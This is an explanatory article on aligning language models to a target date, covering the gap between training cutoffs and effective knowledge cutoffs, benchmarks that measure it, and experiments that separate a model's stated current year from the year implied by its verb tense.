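# Aligning Language Models to a Specified Date: Knowledge, Sense of the Present, and Values

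## What does it mean to align a language model to a date?

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learns from a large body of text to predict which words are likely to come next. That training text comes from many years, and the model's answers can match an earlier year than the latest one in the text. Aligning a model to a date means making it answer as of one chosen year, called the target year. The target year can be the latest year in the training text or a much earlier one.

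### How models learn, and how old their text is

Developers train a language model in two stages: pretraining, which is longer, and then post-training. In pretraining, the model receives passages of text and predicts each next token (a word or a piece of one). After each batch of predictions, the training procedure adjusts the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its output, to make the tokens that actually followed a little more probable. Over billions or trillions of tokens, the model learns grammar, facts, and the opinions people tend to express. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the process as learning complex relationships and abstract features from very large datasets. It adds that recent gains in capability have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use.

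After pretraining, a model continues whatever text it receives, so it answers questions poorly. Post-training turns it into an assistant, usually starting with supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train the model on example requests paired with the responses they want. Anthropic (2026) reports that it pretrained its Claude Sonnet 5.5 model on large, diverse datasets, then did substantial post-training intended to make it an effective assistant whose behaviour fits the values in a document called Claude's constitution. So a model's factual knowledge comes mostly from pretraining, while some of its values come from choices the developer makes afterwards.

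After training, a model's weights normally stay fixed, and developers steer it mainly through the text it receives. The system prompt contains standing instructions that the developer places before a conversation. Anthropic's *System prompts* gives the current date as an example of information a system prompt can provide. A model has no clock, so without a date in its prompt or a tool for looking one up, it can only guess the date from its training.

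The training cutoff is the date after which, according to its developer, a model's training data contains no text. It doesn't show how much the model learned about the final months before that date. Anthropic also publishes a reliable knowledge cutoff, which its *Claude Fable 5.1* defines as the date through which a model's knowledge is "most extensive and reliable". Both dates are June 2026 for Claude Fable 5.1, but for the older Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic puts the training cutoff in July 2025 and the reliable knowledge cutoff in February 2025. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), a study of a classical Chinese model, points out that a model that has had only pretraining cannot report its own cutoff.

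The text a developer collects up to a given date is mostly older than that date, because a web crawl copies whatever is online when it runs, including pages that have been there for years. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, examined C4, a corpus of 156 billion tokens of English from a single crawl in April 2019. They looked up when the Internet Archive had first indexed each of a million randomly sampled pages. By that estimate, 92% of the pages dated from 2011 to 2019, and a long tail was ten to twenty years old when crawled. The dates are rough because the Archive had indexed only about 65% of the addresses in C4, sometimes many months after a page first appeared, and a page may have changed since. But they are precise enough to show that a single month's crawl contains pages from most of a decade.

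Most collections do not record when an author wrote a text. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) reports that the creation dates in C4 and several similar corpora are mostly the dates when documents entered the source collection. A developer who keeps only documents from a 2019 crawl therefore gets documents that existed in 2019, including many written long before then.

Recent years are also thinly covered because people go on writing about a year long after it ends. The Chinese case is an extreme one. The court chronicles that dominate the later material of *Lüshi-1840* stop at 1820, since officials compiled the chronicles of the next reign only in 1856, too late for a model meant to end around 1840. Something similar shows in modern web text. van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, counted how often each year appears after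 the word "In" in the pretraining data of OLMo 2, a model whose developers publish that data. The most frequent year was 2008 in the first stage of pretraining and 2010 in the second, although the data runs to December 2023. (A text that mentions 2008 may of course date from 2020, so the count measures what the text is about more than when people wrote it.)

### One question, several right answers

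The question "Who's the MVP of the last NBA final?" asks for the most valuable player of the latest championship series in American basketball. The answer was Kobe Bryant in 2010, Kawhi Leonard in 2019 and Nikola Jokić in 2023. *Set the Clock* (Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues, 2024) used this question as an example in building a set of questions whose answers keep changing.

Suppose a developer gathers text up to the end of 2023. The collection includes reports of Jokić's award from about six months earlier, along with four years of articles about Leonard's award and thirteen years of articles about Bryant's. A blog post from 2011 that treats Bryant as the latest winner was correct when it was written, and pretraining teaches the model to predict that post just as it does a post from 2023. Nothing in the procedure marks the older post as out of date. The model may therefore learn all three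 answers without a settled way of choosing between them, and may well answer "Leonard" when a question names no year.

If the same model answers "Jokić" when the question specifies 2023, it had already learned the newest fact and only selected the wrong answer. If it still fails, it may never have learned the fact, or the wording may not have elicited it. A single wrong answer is not enough to distinguish these cases.

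The example is invented, but Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern in Llama 2, a Meta model with a training cutoff of September 2022. Its answers matched the correct answers for 2019 better than those for any other year.

### From supplying new facts to choosing among old ones

Research on the subject began with the opposite problem, text newer than anything in the training data. *Mind the Gap* (Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues, 2021) tested models trained on news and scientific abstracts up to September 2017 on articles from 2018 and 2019. It compared them with identical models trained on the same amount of text, some of it from the test period. The measure was perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability that a model gives to each word that actually came next, so lower is better. The models without recent text had perplexity about 6% higher on one news collection,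 8% higher on scientific abstracts and 16% higher on a larger news collection, and the gap grew as the test articles moved further from the end of training. A model 60% larger had lower perplexity overall but went out of date just as fast. That model had 448 million weights, very few by current standards, and the comparison covers only one increase in size. In 2022 Luu and colleagues found the same mismatch across eight tasks and recovered only part of the loss by further pretraining, while Dhingra and colleagues tied facts to explicit dates so that a user could ask about a given year. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which presents models trained on Polish text from before 1918, recounts both studies. Much of this work treated an out-of-date model as one that lacks information. In 2024 Zhao and colleagues suspected that the model often has the information but fails to use it, and they introduced the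 term "temporal alignment" for the remedy.

Temporal alignment means making a model answer from what it already knows about the target year. Other familiar ways of dealing with an old model supply facts it lacks:

- Continual training carries on adjusting the weights as new text arrives. Lazaridou and colleagues tried a simple form of it, and perplexity on newly prominent words fell from about 110 to 66, against a drop from 22.45 to 22.17 over all words. The updated model also got worse at predicting older text, an effect known as catastrophic forgetting.
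- Knowledge editing changes selected weights so that one particular fact comes out differently, for instance the name of a prime minister after an election.
- Retrieval finds relevant documents and puts them in the prompt. The same 2021 study shows why this helps. When the researchers handed over the news article along with the question, a model trained to the end of 2008 did exactly as well on questions about 2009 as one trained to the end of 2009. Without any article, accuracy on questions about who held government office in 2019 dropped substantially as the end of training moved further back.

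A system prompt can supply a fact in the same way. Willison (2026), in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, points to a line in the Opus 4.6 prompt stating that Donald Trump was the current US president, inaugurated in January 2025. Without that line, the model would deny that he was president. Anthropic dropped the line for Opus 4.7, whose reliable knowledge ran to January 2026.

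These methods can all move a model forward past its training cutoff. Temporal alignment cannot, but it can move a model backward. If the target year is 2010 and the model has read plenty about 2010, it needs no new knowledge and only has to be made to use what it learned about that year. In practice, it is hard to distinguish teaching a model new knowledge from getting it to use knowledge it already has. Fine-tuning a model on questions with their 2022 answers might teach it to prefer its 2022 knowledge, or might simply teach it those answers, and an experimenter has to show which happened.

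### Facts, the present year, and values

A date can govern at least three things about a model, and much confusion comes from speaking of "the model's date" as though a model had only one.

Most work on temporal alignment concerns facts, which are the easiest to test because there are records of who held an office or won a prize in a given year.

The model's assumed current year can differ from the date of its facts, and often should. The assumed year determines whether the model writes about an election in the past or future tense and how it calculates the time since an event. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) puts the end of the model's reliable knowledge at the end of May 2026. It instructs the model to answer as a highly informed person from that month would if they were talking to someone from the actual current date, and to warn that information such as who holds an office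 may be out of date. A model that follows these instructions uses the actual current date as the present, even though its reliable knowledge ends in May.

Attitudes and moral judgements also change over time. These include what a model treats as acceptable when it gives advice about marriage, child-rearing or work, and what it assumes most people think. The training text contains both old and new views, just as it contains both old and new facts. However, a model can report that most people in a country disapproved of divorce in some year, which is a factual claim, without making the moral judgement that divorce is shameful when it advises someone. It could therefore describe the attitudes of 1990 accurately and still give advice based on the values of 2020, which is what a user would want for most purposes.

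Success on one of these does not establish success on the others. Even for the present year alone, success can depend on how it is tested. Van Adrichem and colleagues told models in a system prompt what year it was. When asked for the year, the models gave the intended one in 94.6% of cases, across 351 target years. When they completed sentences such as "In 2021 there", the point at which the verb changed from past to present or future tense moved to the intended year in only 1.7% of cases. There is less evidence on values, but it gives no reason to be confident that naming a period is enough. *ChronoCulture* (2026) tested models on survey questions where public opinion had shifted between two periods, and a model's answers for both periods usually fitted the same one.

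The way models learn gives some reason to expect such splits. Van Adrichem and colleagues found that OLMo 2's verb tense follows its pretraining data, but that the model learns to answer "what year is it?" consistently only during supervised fine-tuning. A model's values come partly from pretraining text and partly from its developer's deliberate choices. A method that changes what the model learned at one stage may therefore leave what it learned at other stages unchanged.

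### Why anyone would want it

The most common reason to align a model to a date is to get current answers. Most people who ask who runs a company want to know who runs it now, and don't think to add the year. For this purpose, the model can keep all its older knowledge, as long as it uses the newest by default.

Forecasting has a much stricter requirement. An economist testing whether a model could have predicted share prices in 2015 must be sure that it has not learned what happened in 2016. Researchers call this kind of hindsight lookahead bias. Instructing a model to answer as of 2015 leaves the later knowledge in its weights, where it may still influence the forecast. *Time Machine GPT* (Drinkall, Rahimikia and colleagues, 2024) therefore released models with no access to later text. *Wieszcz-XIX* describes them as twelve small English models, each trained from scratch on Wikipedia revisions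 and news from before a cutoff year between 2011 and 2022. *DatedGPT* (2026) takes the same approach, with a pretraining set for each year from 2013 to 2024. It sorts documents by crawl date, which suits the purpose because a page collected in 2015 may be much older but cannot be newer.

Historians and literary scholars instead want a model that writes and reasons with the vocabulary and assumptions of a period. The Polish and Chinese models above are examples, as is TimeCapsuleLLM, a project mentioned in *Wieszcz-XIX* whose models are trained only on London texts from 1800 to 1875. These users consider a modern attitude in a nineteenth-century voice as much an error as a wrong date.

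The last use is to keep a model's moral and social defaults current. Lazaridou and colleagues raised it briefly in 2021. Their models had trouble with terms such as "MeToo" and "BlackLivesMatter", and they argued that a model from before 2020 could miss how public support for such movements had grown and how people's language about them had changed, and so produce dated, biased language. They did not measure the attitudes themselves. They also warned that updating a model can add new prejudices, so a developer who wants a model to reflect present norms still has to decide which current attitudes to teach it.

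## Why does a model's knowledge lag behind its training cutoff?

Llama 3.1 8B, a 2024 Meta model, has a training cutoff of December 2023. Van Adrichem and colleagues compared it with old versions of Wikipedia and found that it best matched the May 2019 version. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) asked the post-trained version about news events, and its answers became much worse for events from March 2023 onward.

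Both results can be right because they measure different things. A model can learn about a subject mostly from old text and still pick up some recent facts about it. There are therefore two lags to explain. A model's knowledge as a whole matches a year well before the cutoff, and even its newest knowledge often ends some months before the cutoff.

### Finding the version a model fits best

*Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method behind the Wikipedia date. It defines a model's effective cutoff for a source as the date of the version the model predicts best. For example, a Wikipedia article about a city reads differently in 2017 and in 2022, and a model that learned mostly from the 2017 text should predict the 2017 wording better.

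The method measures this with perplexity, where lower is better. For a text of N tokens it is

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ log p(token | all the tokens before it) )

where the sum runs over every token in the text. If a model gave each correct token a probability of 1/20, its perplexity would be 20. Perfect prediction gives 1. Cheng and colleagues used it as follows:

1. They took about 5,000 of the most frequently edited Wikipedia articles and downloaded each one as it stood every month from April 2016 to April 2023.
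2. They computed the model's perplexity on the first 512 tokens of every version.
3. For each month they averaged the results, leaving out the highest and lowest 2.5%. (An article that briefly turns into a redirect page can produce an extreme value.)
4. They rescaled the monthly averages so that the model's best month became 0 and its worst became 1, since raw perplexities are not comparable between unrelated models.
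5. They read off the month with the lowest value as the effective cutoff.

The dip is often broad, so Cheng and colleagues advise treating the date of its lowest point as the middle of a range of dates. That date was the same for Pythia models from 460 million to 12 billion weights, and samples of 100 articles gave the same date as the full set.

GPT-Neo, GPT-J and Pythia were all trained on the Pile, an open dataset with a copy of Wikipedia from March 2020. All three fitted March 2020 best, so the method recovers a known date when the data is simple. The models trained on more web text fitted dates much earlier than their newest data. RedPajama's training data includes a full copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, yet the model fitted mid-2019 best. Falcon-RW's web data ran to February 2023 and excluded every page on wikipedia.org. The model still had a clear best fit, around January 2020, because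 it had learned Wikipedia text from other sites that copy it.

Van Adrichem and colleagues later applied the method to five newer models. The table shows some of the dates that they and Cheng and colleagues found, with the training cutoffs listed by van Adrichem and colleagues.

| Model | Training cutoff | Best-fitting Wikipedia version | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J 6B | September 2020 | March 2020 | 6 |
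| OLMo 7B | February/March 2023 | February/March 2020 | 36 |
| Falcon-RW 7B | January/February 2023 | January 2020 | 36–37 |
| RedPajama 7B | June 2023 | June 2019 | 48 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | December 2023 | November 2020 | 37 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | December 2023 | May 2019 | 55 |
| OLMo 2 7B | December 2023 | September 2018 | 63 |

The Wikipedia versions that Cheng and colleagues collected stop in April 2023, so they can't date any model's knowledge later than that. For a model with a December 2023 cutoff, this limit explains at most eight months of the gap. The average gap across the 13 models that van Adrichem and colleagues compare is 2.71 years, whereas an estimate from verb tense (discussed in the next section) comes within about ten months of the cutoff.

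A model can have low perplexity on a page and still fail to give the page's facts when asked. Suppose a new prime minister takes office in 2022 and an editor updates the country's article. The name takes up only a few of the 512 tokens, and the rest of the score depends on phrasing and layout. A model could predict the 2019 version of the article best and still name the new prime minister, or predict the 2022 version best and name the old one.

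The rescaling in step 4 also hides how deep the dip is, because a curve that falls by 1% and one that falls by half both run from 1 to 0. Some months' text may also be easier for any model to predict. *Lüshi-1840* deals with this by dividing each score by a modern reference model's score on the same text. Cheng and colleagues have no such reference, but different models have their minimum in different months on identical pages, which is some evidence that the dips don't come only from the text.

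### Old copies in new data

To find out why the dates were so old, Cheng and colleagues searched nearly four trillion tokens of training data. For each Wikipedia article, they retrieved the ten most similar documents and compared each one with every monthly version of the article. They counted a document as a copy if it differed from at least one version by less than 20% of its length, and assigned each copy to the month it matched most closely. The months with the most copies generally had the lowest perplexity.

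Much of the old text comes from new crawls. Dodge and colleagues found pages ten or twenty years old in a single month's crawl, and a 2023 crawl contains versions of Wikipedia articles going back to 2016. In RedPajama's data, over 80% of the Wikipedia documents are versions from before 2023, even though its developers added a complete 2023 copy of Wikipedia.

Duplicates make the imbalance worse. Developers normally run a deduplication step, which deletes repeated text so that a page copied across hundreds of sites does not count hundreds of times. But a small difference can be enough to get past the filter:

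- Falcon-RW's data contains two copies of a passage on the Qing dynasty that differ only in the numbers of their footnotes.
- C4's developers deleted repeated runs of three sentences, yet two biographies of the actress Natalie Portman survived that differ only in their line breaks.
- An article on the actor Adam Sandler appears ten times, word for word, in the part of RedPajama's data that comes from web crawls.

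Older versions of Wikipedia articles have had more time to spread across the web, while developers usually add the official copy of Wikipedia to the training data once.

The best evidence that the number of copies sets the date comes from two sets of Pythia models. One set was trained on the Pile, whose creators deliberately included three copies of its March 2020 Wikipedia, and the other on a deduplicated version. Without the repeats, the sharp minimum at March 2020 disappeared and the effective cutoff moved earlier, towards the older copies from web crawls. (Van Adrichem and colleagues list March 2020 for the deduplicated models too, which conflicts with this.) So deduplication can move a model's effective cutoff earlier if it removes repeats of the version the developer wanted and leaves older versions in place. The comparison also suggests that developers could counter this by deliberately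 repeating the version from the target date.

Old pages in new crawls are the better documented of the two causes, because Cheng and colleagues counted them. Some duplicates also survive filtering, but it is unclear how much of the lag they account for, because nobody in these studies removed them and retrained the model. The two causes also overlap, since a crawl must pick up an old page before a filter can miss it.

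All of this evidence comes from open datasets. Cheng and colleagues also tested three models whose training data is unpublished. Llama 2 and Mistral matched much older versions of Wikipedia, while Google's Gemma matched versions from roughly 2021. Cheng and colleagues call these results speculative because they could not check them against the training text. The leading models of 2026 can't be checked this way either, and their developers may well have better filters by now. OLMo 2's gap of more than five years suggests that the problem persisted at the end of 2023.

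### Asking about dated events

The perplexity method needs token probabilities, which most commercial models do not expose. Pęzik and colleagues therefore built a test that only requires asking a model questions. They sampled about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025, had a language model draft about 8,400 questions, and selected 1,713 of them by hand. Each question had to ask about something nobody could have known before the news broke, such as who was shot outside a New York hotel on December 4, 2024. They excluded questions about scheduled events and any others whose answers a model could infer.

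Each model answers all the questions and is instructed to write "I don't know" if it can't answer one. A second language model scores each answer from 0 to 2 for how well it matches the correct answer. On 500 questions, its scores agreed well with those of two human annotators (Cohen's kappa of 0.81 and 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement).

The researchers then put the scores in date order and run a changepoint algorithm called PELT. It divides the timeline into segments, each with its own average score, and looks for the division that minimises

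Σ (spread of scores around the average of their segment) + penalty × (number of breaks)

The penalty stops it from adding a break for every random dip. A date where the average drops may mark the end of the model's knowledge.

GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025, has three different cutoff dates. Pęzik and colleagues give its declared cutoff as July 2024. Their algorithm found one break, in September 2023, where the average score fell from 0.72 to 0.19. When the model was asked for its cutoff, its output was September 2021.

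The September 2021 answer is probably the least informative of the three. September 2021 is the declared cutoff of GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, and OpenChat 3.5, from a different developer, also gave it as its own cutoff. The models that gave this answer may have learned the date from the large amount of web text about ChatGPT, or from ChatGPT's output.

The gap between the declared and detected dates is harder to interpret. GPT-OSS-120B scored poorly even on 2021 and 2022, so the drop in its scores is small in absolute terms. The public *LLMLagBench* leaderboard, kept by Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, puts the break in August 2023. On it, the model averages 0.24 on events of 2024 and 0.11 on events of 2025. Those scores would be consistent with the model knowing a little about 2024, but too little for the algorithm to mark a separate boundary.

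Other models come closer to their declared dates. Grok 4 has a first, smaller drop in November 2024, the month declared by its developer, xAI, and its largest drop in January 2025. Its self-reported date was about a year before the declared one. On the leaderboard, Google's Gemini 3 Pro is at December 2024, one month before its declared date. Claude Opus 4.5 has its last break in January 2025, seven months before the declared date listed on the leaderboard, August 2025.

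Many models also have an earlier break. In Pęzik and colleagues' results, at least eleven models from nine developers have one dated February 19 or 26, 2023. They suggest that Claude Sonnet 4's February 2023 break may mark the end of an initial round of pretraining, with lighter updates after it, but nine companies are unlikely to have stopped collecting data in the same week. Either they relied on the same web crawls, or the questions become harder at that point. The leaderboard gives some support to the second explanation. Claude Opus 4.5, which has no break there, drops from 1.71 in February 2023 to 1.11 in March and recovers to 1.43 in April.

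This kind of test also cannot distinguish missing knowledge from reluctance to answer. After its break in October 2023, GPT-4o declined 99% of the questions, but post-training could produce that behaviour whatever the pretraining data contained. *FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) shows how large this effect can be, using multiple-choice questions on financial facts from January to September 2026. GPT-6 Astra got 53.8% right when it had to pick one of four options, compared with 25% for guessing, but it chose "I don't know" for 96.4% of the questions when that option was added.

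Even a model that tries to answer may fail on something it has read. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026), which tests models trained on historical text, makes this point about its own questions on 2,344 past events. Because the news questions name a specific event, they test whether the model has the newest knowledge, not whether it uses it by default. Zhao and colleagues found that when a question names no year, Llama 2 answers mostly as of 2019, even though it could know a fact from 2022.

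### The last months before the cutoff

A model knows little about the months just before its cutoff, and old copies of Wikipedia do not explain why. The usual explanation is that an event from the month before a crawl has only its first reports, and a model recalls a fact less reliably when the fact appears fewer times in its training data.

If that is right, knowledge should fade gradually, and for several models it does. OpenAI declares a cutoff of September 30, 2024 for GPT-5. On the leaderboard, the model scores 1.86 for events of May 2024, 0.91 for July, 0.51 for September and 0.03 for December. Each score is based on only about 30 questions, but the downward trend is clear enough.

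*FinCutBench* measures this fade directly in the newest models. Its 9,000 questions, 200 for each month from January 2023 to September 2026, cover Chinese and US markets. Li and colleagues fit the monthly accuracy with a line that starts flat at a high level, declines steadily, then stays flat at a low level. They define the boundary as the first month at the low level. To check whether later questions were harder, they gave the same questions to four older Qwen2.5 models. Between the first and last four months of the test window, accuracy fell by 46.8 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Sol and by 3.3 points for the older models.

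By this measure, the newest models hardly lag at all. The boundary matches the declared cutoff month for Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Haiku 5.5, and falls two months after the declared cutoff for GPT-6 Astra and four months after it for GPT-5.6 Sol. However, the boundary marks the end of the decline. Claude Haiku 5.5 begins to get worse in October 2025 and reaches its low level in June 2026, its declared cutoff, so dating the model by the start of the decline would give a lag of eight months.

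The evidence that thin coverage causes this fade is indirect. None of these studies compared the amount of training text about each of the last months with the model's recall of that month. A developer who stopped the main crawl early and then added smaller batches of newer text would produce much the same curve. *Lüshi-1840* comes closest to a direct test. It takes year-by-year histories written after the model's cutoff and measures how well the model predicts each year's events compared with a reference model. This indicates how much of the record of a given year the model learned from, but the study applies the method to a cutoff around 1840, not to the last months of a modern crawl.

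### Why one date on a model card misleads

Developers build a training set from many sources, each with its own end date and number of old copies. The original LLaMA learned from an August 2022 copy of Wikipedia and from web crawls that ended in 2020. Any news it learned from the crawls therefore stopped about two years before its Wikipedia text, so no single date describes both.

The lag also depends on the type of source. Newspapers seldom rewrite an article after publishing it, so training data rarely contains conflicting versions. When Cheng and colleagues ran their method on *New York Times* articles, perplexity began to rise in early 2020 for the models whose crawls ended that year, with no sign of a long lag. By contrast, encyclopedia articles and tax codes are revised, and a model trained on several versions of the same text will fit one better than the others. Cheng and colleagues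 give the example of someone asking for tax advice from a model whose advertised cutoff is 2023 but whose knowledge of the tax code fits 2022.

The boundary also varies by subject. For Claude Haiku 5.5, Li and colleagues find a boundary of March 2026 for movements of whole markets and June 2026 for industry news. They find August 2026 for economic policy, but this is probably unreliable because it is two months after the declared cutoff and at the edge of their test window. GPT-5.6 Sol is more accurate on US questions than on Chinese ones, yet its boundary for the US market is three months earlier than for the Chinese market.

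Some developers now publish more than one cutoff date for a model. Google gives March 2026 for Gemini 3.8 Flash but warns that its knowledge of some domains stops at January 2025. Anthropic gives two dates for Claude Haiku 4.5, five months apart. Li and colleagues measured a knowledge boundary that matches the earlier date, February 2025, but their estimate is uncertain. The model's accuracy fell only from 37.0% to 27.2% at the boundary, and when they repeated the analysis on resampled questions, the date ranged from July 2024 to April 2025.

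In forecasting tests, the risk is the opposite, that a model may know more than its stated cutoff implies. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that a model's knowledge can extend a few months past that date. It recommends treating the release date as the only strict upper limit, provided the developer does not later add newer facts through the system prompt.

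## What year does a language model take it to be?

Even without a clock or a date in its prompt, a language model must choose a tense when it writes about a recent year. Van Adrichem and colleagues used that choice to estimate which year a model treats as the present, and compared it with the year the model gives when asked. In the post-trained OLMo 2 models, the two differ by no more than about a year. But they come from different stages of training, and most methods that change one don't change the other.

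### The year implied by verb tense

The test uses an unfinished sentence such as "In 1960 there". If the likeliest next word is "was", the model is treating 1960 as past. The researchers repeat the prompt for every year in a range such as 1950 to 2050. The associative current year is the first year y for which

p(was or were | "In y there") < p(is, are or will | "In y there")

Suppose a model gives the past forms a probability of 70% for 2021, 55% for 2022 and 35% for 2023, and gives the three present and future forms 25%, 40% and 60%. Its associative current year is 2023, when the present and future forms become more probable than the past forms. Present and future count together because English often uses the present tense for the future, as in "In 2025 there is an election scheduled". The five verb forms received more than 90% of the probability on average in every model tested, so ignoring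 other words makes little difference.

Van Adrichem and colleagues applied the test to 13 base models, which have had only pretraining. The associative year was on average 0.85 years from the training cutoff, while the best-fitting version of Wikipedia was 2.71 years from it. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, switches tense at 2022, a year before its cutoff year. The associative year matched the cutoff year for four models, was earlier for eight and was later for one.

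The comparison with Wikipedia is a little unfair, since a model's knowledge of Wikipedia may really be that old. Tense is the better way to guess a cutoff that a developer has not published. The 13 models also provide less evidence than 13 models with different cutoffs would, because ten of them have a cutoff of either September 2020 or December 2023.

A finer version of the test adds a month to the prompt. Its average error was 0.75 years, but more than half of that came from OLMo 2 7B, which switched tense at January 2029. Without that model, the average error was under five months. The switch also appeared with six other sentence openings. Another test put the verb before the year, as in "The mood was celebratory in 2019" and "The mood is celebratory in 2019". The probability of both sentences rose towards the cutoff year and dropped sharply there. The drop locates the cutoff reasonably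 well, but it is weaker evidence of a switch in tense because both probabilities fell together.

A model's choice of tense can imply a current year close to its training cutoff, even though most of its training text is older. The verb after "In 2022 there" depends only on text that mentions 2022, so old pages about 2008 don't affect it. Few people wrote about 2022 before it arrived, so most of the text that mentions it, however little there is, treats it as present or past.

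The researchers counted verbs in samples of OLMo 2's data to check whether the training text sets the associative year. One count included only the exact phrase "In [year] there" followed by a verb, while the other included any sentence that contained both "in [year]" and one of the five verbs. They then applied the same definition of the associative year to these counts. OLMo 2's pretraining has two stages, a long one on general web text and a shorter one on a smaller, curated collection.

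| Source of the estimate | First stage | Second stage |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 2021 | 2023 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 2022 | 2024 |
| Counts of the exact phrase | 2020 | 2024 |
| Counts within a sentence | 2017 | 2023 |

At the change of stage, the year moved later in both models and both counts. The models' associative year was steady within each stage and hardly changed in post-training. The researchers did not run the direct test, which would be to retrain a model on pretraining data with altered dates, but the agreement between the models and the counts is hard to explain unless the dates in the data influence the models' year. It also means that a fairly small amount of recent text can move the year if it comes last.

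### The year a model states

The declarative current year is the year a model gives when asked. Van Adrichem and colleagues measure it by giving the model ten prompts, averaging its most probable answer to each, and rounding to a whole year. A base model gets text to continue, such as "Today, the year is", and a post-trained model gets a question or an instruction, such as "As of today, what is the year?" If nine prompts produced 2023 and one produced 2013, the declarative current year would be 2022.

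Before post-training, the year OLMo 2 gave varied with the prompt. After its second stage of pretraining, the 1B model's answers averaged 2011, with a standard deviation of 15 years across the ten prompts, and it assigned a probability of only about 6% to the year it gave. The 7B model's answers averaged 2016, with a standard deviation of 3.8 years. After supervised fine-tuning, both models gave 2023 every time, with average probabilities of 60% and 53%. The newest data was from 2023, which was also the most common year in the fine-tuning examples. Later stages of post-training changed these results little.

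Some of this improvement could come from the test itself. Base and post-trained models received different prompts, and the researchers put a good deal of effort into finding ten that made both kinds of model produce a year at all. They also ran a better-controlled experiment, in which they fine-tuned the 1B model themselves on different versions of the same examples:

- With the examples unchanged, the model gave 2023 on every prompt, with an average probability of 47.5%.
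- With every example containing a number of 1000 or more removed, which left 76% of the data, the model gave 2021 on nine of the ten prompts and no year on the other. Its average probability for the year was only 19%.
- With a constant added to every four-digit number, the stated year moved by almost exactly that constant. Adding 200 produced a model that gave the year as 2223. Of eight such models, seven hit the intended year and one missed by a year.

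Even when the examples contained no years, learning to follow instructions was therefore enough to make the answers agree with one another, but not to make them correct. The years in the examples determined which year the model gave. The third version is crude, since it also changed prices, populations and any other four-digit numbers. A developer who reused old instruction data on a freshly pretrained model could expect it to state an old year, regardless of what its verbs implied.

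### Looking for the year inside the model

Van Adrichem and colleagues intervened on OLMo 2 7B while it was running to test whether the two abilities depend on different computations, which is possible even when their outputs agree.

As a model processes a prompt, it represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations, and revises the list in a series of layers. The researchers looked for a one-dimensional subspace, which is in effect a single dial: one weighted combination of those numbers that determines the verb's tense. They tested it by swapping its setting between prompts:

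1. Run the model on "In 1950, there" and record the setting at the last token of the year.
2. Run it on "In 2300, there", but replace the setting with the recorded one.
3. See whether the next verb changes from future to past.

They found such a dial in layers 4 to 22 of the model's 32. A randomly chosen combination of numbers succeeded in only 14% of cases, the share of test pairs where the verb needed no change. In a model with random weights, they found nothing that worked.

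Swapping in the setting from a number in a sum, such as the 1945 in "7 * 8 + 1945 is", also changed the tense more than 90% of the time in some early layers, but only 35% of the time by layer 20. The dial probably carries the size of any year-like number in the early layers and becomes specific to dates later. The test years ran from 1000 to 4000, so most were centuries away from the present. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the model distinguishes past from future, but much weaker evidence about how it places the boundary at 2023.

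In another experiment, van Adrichem and colleagues switched off parts of the computation, five layers at a time. Tense changed most when they switched off early layers at the year or late layers at the end of the prompt. Earlier research found a similar pattern when models recall facts about a named thing, and van Adrichem and colleagues conclude that a model looks up the tense that goes with a year much as it looks up a fact about a person or place.

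To study the year the model states, they switched off the same kinds of parts while it answered four types of prompt: "What is the date today?", "What is the current year?", "Date today:" and "Current year:". The results were similar within each type, but the tokens and layers that mattered differed between types. The first token often had the largest effect even when it had nothing to do with time, probably because models tend to attend heavily to the first token whatever it is.

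This is a weaker result than the one for tense. The researchers found no shared pathway with four kinds of prompt, but one may still exist. The model also seems to have been the base version, since they use the same name for it elsewhere and needed worked examples to make it give a year. If so, they were looking for the mechanism behind an ability that they say the model acquires only in fine-tuning. The experiments on changing the year are stronger evidence that the two are separate.

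### Trying to change the year

Van Adrichem and colleagues tried three ways to make OLMo 2 1B treat a different year as the present. The simplest was a system prompt, "The current year is", followed by the target year. They tested every target from 1900 to 2250. A model with ordinary fine-tuning stated the target year in 50.7% of cases and was off by 6.82 years on average. A second model, whose fine-tuning data included the system prompt "The current year is 2023", was right in 94.6% of cases, with an average error of less than half a year. It learned to read the year from the prompt, even though 2023 was the only year used there during fine-tuning and it could have learned to always say 2023.

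The system prompt had almost no effect on tense. The second model's associative year matched the target in six of the 351 cases (1.7%). The switch in tense stayed between 2019 and 2030 whatever year the prompt named.

The second method was fine-tuning on examples with shifted years, using the eight models described above. The third was weight editing, which directly alters a small set of weights. The researchers used ROME to change the stated year by rewriting the single fact "The current year is". For tense, they used MEMIT, which can change many associations at once, and trained it on which verbs should follow which years. The training sentences began with phrases such as "During 2019 she" so that they differed from the test.

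The table gives the stated year first and the year implied by tense second.

| Target | System prompt (second model) | Shifted fine-tuning | Edit to stated year | Edit to tense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 1988 / 2022 | 1988 / 2020 | 1988 / 2023 | 2023 / 1988 |
| 2005 | 2005 / 2020 | 2005 / 2020 | 2005 / 2023 | 2023 / 1999 |
| 2008 | 2008 / 2020 | 2008 / 2020 | 2008 / 2022 | 2023 / 2005 |
| 2017 | 2017 / 2020 | 2017 / 2020 | 2017 / 2022 | 2022 / 2017 |
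| 2029 | 2029 / 2029 | 2030 / 2029 | 2029 / 2022 | 2023 / 2029 |
| 2041 | 2041 / 2024 | 2041 / 2040 | 2041 / 2020 | 2023 / 2041 |
| 2058 | 2058 / 2030 | 2058 / 2050 | 2058 / 2022 | 2023 / 2060 |
| 2223 | 2223 / 2023 | 2223 / 2022 | 2223 / 2020 | 2022 / 2223 |

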